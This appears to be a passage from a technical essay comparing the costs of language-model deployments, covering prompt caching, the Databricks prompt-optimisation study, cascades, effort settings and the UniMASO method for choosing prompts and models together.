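Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The next table shows the cost of 1,000 cases at the October 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Each case has a 400-token message and a 200-token answer. The last three columns compare a short prompt with a 5,000-token written policy.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read and written | 100-token prompt | 5,000-token policy | Same policy, cached |
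|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $15.00 | $64.00 | $15.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $6.00 | $25.60 | $6.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $3.00 | $12.80 | $3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | $1.50 | $6.40 | $1.90 |

Without caching, Haiku with the long policy costs more per case than Opus with a short prompt, even though Haiku's prices are a quarter of Opus's. With caching, Haiku saves $4.10 per 1,000 cases, so a $50 optimisation pays for itself after about 12,200 cases.

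The optimisation might cost less than $50 at these prices. GEPA's searches averaged about 3,900 rollouts, which would cost about $7 on Haiku with the policy cached. A hundred calls to Opus as the writer, each with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would add $6. A total of about $13 lowers the break-even volume to about 3,300 cases, but 300 extra labels at $1 each would raise it to about 76,000.

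These figures apply only if Opus can do the task with a short prompt. If the task depends on private conventions, Opus needs the policy too. The fair comparison is then between $6.60 and $1.90, and the developer has to pay to work out those conventions whichever model applies them.

Prompt caching makes long guidance affordable. The provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1. The table leaves out the storage cost, which is small if many cases share the text.

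Caching therefore saves money only if cases arrive before the cache expires. A shop that gets one message every ten minutes would find the five-minute cache empty each time, so it would pay 25% extra and save nothing. With the one-hour cache, it would pay twice the normal price for the first message and a tenth of the normal price for each of the next five. The total would be 2.5 times the normal price of one reading, compared with six times without caching.

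Martin, who works at Anthropic, said in an October 2026 talk that changing a single byte of the opening text makes the stored text useless, according to Huxiu's Chinese account, *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026). The policy should therefore come first and the customer's message last. Putting the date or the customer's name at the top, or placing different worked examples for each case before the policy, would mean paying full price for all 5,000 tokens. When Martin and colleagues corrected the use of caching in a set of internal benchmarks, costs fell by up to 72% with little change in performance.

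Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait in a queue, and customers can combine this discount with caching. Queuing would suit a yearly review of old complaints better than a search for messages that need an answer today.

### The Databricks study

Databricks' September 2025 study, *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*, reports much larger savings than these. Databricks sells the optimiser as part of a platform for building agents, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

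The task was to turn documents from finance, law, commerce and healthcare into structured records. Some documents had more than 100 pages, and some records had more than 70 fields. Databricks tried the optimisers MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA. GEPA gave the best results, but it made about three times as many model calls as the others and took two to three hours instead of one. The table compares the open model gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 4.1, showing scores on new documents relative to untuned Opus.

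| Follower | Score compared with untuned Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | −2.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, tuned | +2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, untuned | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, tuned | +6.4 points |

With a tuned prompt, the open model beat untuned Opus at about one ninetieth of the cost per request, even though its prompt had grown longer. But when both models had tuned prompts, Opus led by 4.2 points, twice its lead when neither did. A company with expensive errors could reasonably still choose Opus.

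Using a stronger model to write the guidance added very little. Guidance written by Claude Sonnet 4 raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.3 points, and guidance written by gpt-oss-120b itself raised it by 4.0. The 0.3-point difference could easily be chance, although Databricks presents it as a benefit of using a stronger writer. Nearly all of the gain came from running the optimiser, so most of the saving would have been available without a second model.

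Prices have also changed since the study. Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, 3.75 times as much as Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 used the same number of tokens and the open model's price stayed the same, the cost ratio would fall from 90 to 24. If accuracy is equal, that saving would still quickly cover the cost of an ordinary search.

Databricks also compared prompt optimisation with fine-tuning on part of the same benchmark, using GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning added 1.9 points, prompt optimisation with GEPA added 2.1, and the two together added 4.8. GPT-4.1 with the tuned prompt was about 20% cheaper to serve than the fine-tuned model, despite the prompt's length. The estimate uses OpenAI's prices for fine-tuned models, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains an open model and runs it on its own machines. Using both methods cost about 22% more to serve than fine-tuning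 alone. The open model with a tuned prompt scored within 0.3% of that combination at a fifteenth of the serving cost.

The combined cost of optimisation and serving was consistent with the break-even formula. At 1,000 requests, optimisation made up a large part of the total. At 100,000, serving cost much more than optimisation, and at 10 million, optimisation was too small to show on the chart. For 100,000 requests, tuned gpt-oss-120b was about ten times cheaper than the alternatives. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and tuned Sonnet 4 cost about the same, and tuned Opus cost the most. The totals cover only optimisation and serving, not what a company loses when a record is wrong.

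At very high volumes, fine-tuning a small model may be a better choice than giving it long guidance. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier at Airbnb that screens content under the company's policy on transparent pricing. It receives thousands of requests a minute and has to respond to each within 200 milliseconds. On 10,000 held-out examples, a fine-tuned model with about 2 billion effective weights matched the quality of the leading models in under 100 milliseconds, at roughly 1% of the cost. At 2,000 requests a minute, even the shop's $50 would pay for itself in less than two minutes, so speed, accuracy and the price of each request matter much more than the cost of preparing the model.

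### Sending only the hard cases to the strong model

A developer can use different models for different cases. In a cascade, the cheap model tries every case and passes on to the strong model a share h that it seems unlikely to get right. The average cost per case is then f + hF, where f and F are the costs of running the cheap and strong models on one case. A router instead chooses a model before either has tried the case. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) cites FrugalGPT as a learned cascade and RouteLLM as a router trained on records of which answers people preferred.

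In the shop's example, suppose the guided cheap model makes five more errors per 100 cases than the strong one, and each error costs $1. The table shows the average cost per case, in cents, when the shop sends a fifth of its messages to the strong model.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Extra errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for every case | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Guided cheap model for every case | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
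| A fifth sent on, including 90% of the extra errors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| A fifth sent on at random | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The saving depends almost entirely on recognising which cases to send to the strong model. This is difficult if the cheap model is confident when it is wrong. The strong model also has to be better on those cases, which isn't guaranteed. At SF Express, sending Opus the appeals that the compiled rules couldn't settle made the system less accurate than approving them automatically.

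In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted instructions to each model and tested them on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model, so its result can't be credited to the instructions alone. Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks and the full cost of the model calls at three budget settings.

Matching a frontier model at 7% of the cost would save 46.5 cents on a task that costs 50 cents with the frontier model, but Nambiar's costs exclude developer time. If a developer paid $100 an hour took two days to adapt the instructions, it would take about 3,400 tasks to recover that $1,600. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark does this automatically, but a bank might have to pay people to check.

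### Running the strong model with less reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens at the higher price for output. Some providers offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons. At the October prices, 1,000 of the shop's messages cost $22.00 with Opus 5.5 and a short prompt if Opus writes 1,000 tokens per message, and $6.00 if it writes 200. Haiku with the cached policy costs $5.90 if it writes 1,000 tokens per message. If Opus can answer well after little reasoning, it could therefore cost about the same as a guided Haiku that reasons at length, with no optimisation to pay for first.

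Martin's talk included a search of this kind, on about 50 synthetic customer support tickets. The starting point was Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort with a basic prompt, and the program's task was to cut costs without lowering the score. Huxiu describes its main steps:

1. It switched to Opus 5 at low effort, which raised the score considerably and cut the cost slightly.
2. It tried Sonnet 5 at low effort, which cut the cost sharply but lowered the score somewhat.
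3. It edited the prompt, which brought the score back up.

The final version scored higher than the original and cost 90% less. Most of the saving came from changing the model and the effort setting, while the better prompt made the cheaper model good enough to use. Guidance plays the same role when a stronger model writes it for a cheaper one, but here the program tried the simpler changes first.

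Most developers should probably expect to save less than 90%. That figure was measured against an older model at an expensive setting, and the test had 50 tickets, so one ticket moves the score by two points. Anthropic also sells all the models involved. Martin advises more generally that a smarter model at low effort often costs less and does better than a weaker one at high effort, because it needs fewer tokens to solve the problem. A developer can check this cheaply by running both models on the same labelled cases and comparing the total bill instead of the price per token.

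Old guidance can make a newer model more expensive to run. Martin's example was prompts that tell a model to think step by step or check its work repeatedly. Newer models already do this where it helps, so the instructions mostly make them write more. In a test on the support tickets, Martin added such instructions to a prompt and moved it from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. Removing them lowered the cost and improved the score. This is another reason to retest guidance after changing models, even when its rules are still correct.

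Anthropic's cost checklist in the *Claude Cookbook* starts with a capable model, a test and a baseline measurement. It then covers caching, shorter inputs and outputs, and queued requests, and ends with finding the cheapest model and effort setting that still meets the quality bar. Following this order, the developer learns what the strong model can achieve, and what it costs when used efficiently, before paying to replace it. An estimate of F based on a wasteful setup would overstate the benefit of the split.

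### Choosing the prompt and the model together

The best prompt depends on the model that follows it, so choosing the prompt and the model separately can miss a good combination. Cai and colleagues studied this problem in teams of agents, each with its own prompt and a choice of five models. Giving every agent the strongest model wastes money on routine roles, while a weak model may fail in a demanding role whatever prompt it gets.

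Their method, UniMASO, tests combinations of a prompt and a model for each agent. A judge compares the new combination with the current one, looking at how well the agent performs its own role, how useful its output is to the next agents, and how good the final answer is. These judgments give a preference score U between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. If the new version costs η times as much to run, UniMASO considers it further only if

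$$U\,\eta^{-\lambda} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With λ at 0.2, as in the experiments, a version that doubles the cost needs a score above 0.57, while one that halves it needs only 0.44. Like GEPA, UniMASO then drops dominated versions, but it compares them on both quality and cost. The agents also propose models for the whole team, because a choice that helps one agent can cause problems for the next.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks: mathematics, science, function calls, programming and questions over several documents. Costs are token counts weighted by each model's price.

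| Arrangement | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Team using DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, tuned prompts | 69.79 | 208.3 |
| Team using Qwen3.5-27B throughout, tuned prompts | 68.17 | 47.4 |
| Single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, untuned | 66.68 | 31.5 |
| Single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, tuned prompt | 68.25 | 30.7 |
| Team with models and prompts chosen by UniMASO | 70.40 | 30.9 |

UniMASO's team scored slightly higher than the team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, and cost 85.2% less. Its lead comes from mathematics, where it scored 82.4 and the all-Pro team scored 78.1. On the other four benchmarks, it scored 0.3 points lower on average.

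A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt saved just as much, so most of that 85% comes from not running a large team on an expensive model. The mixed team cost about the same as the single agent and scored 2.2 points higher, which better measures what Cai and colleagues gained by choosing prompts and models together. The team did better at mathematics, science and questions over documents, but 3.8 points worse at programming. The reported costs cover only running the finished team. A developer would also have to add to C the cost of searching over every agent's prompt and model, which is a much larger search than a single agent with one prompt needs.
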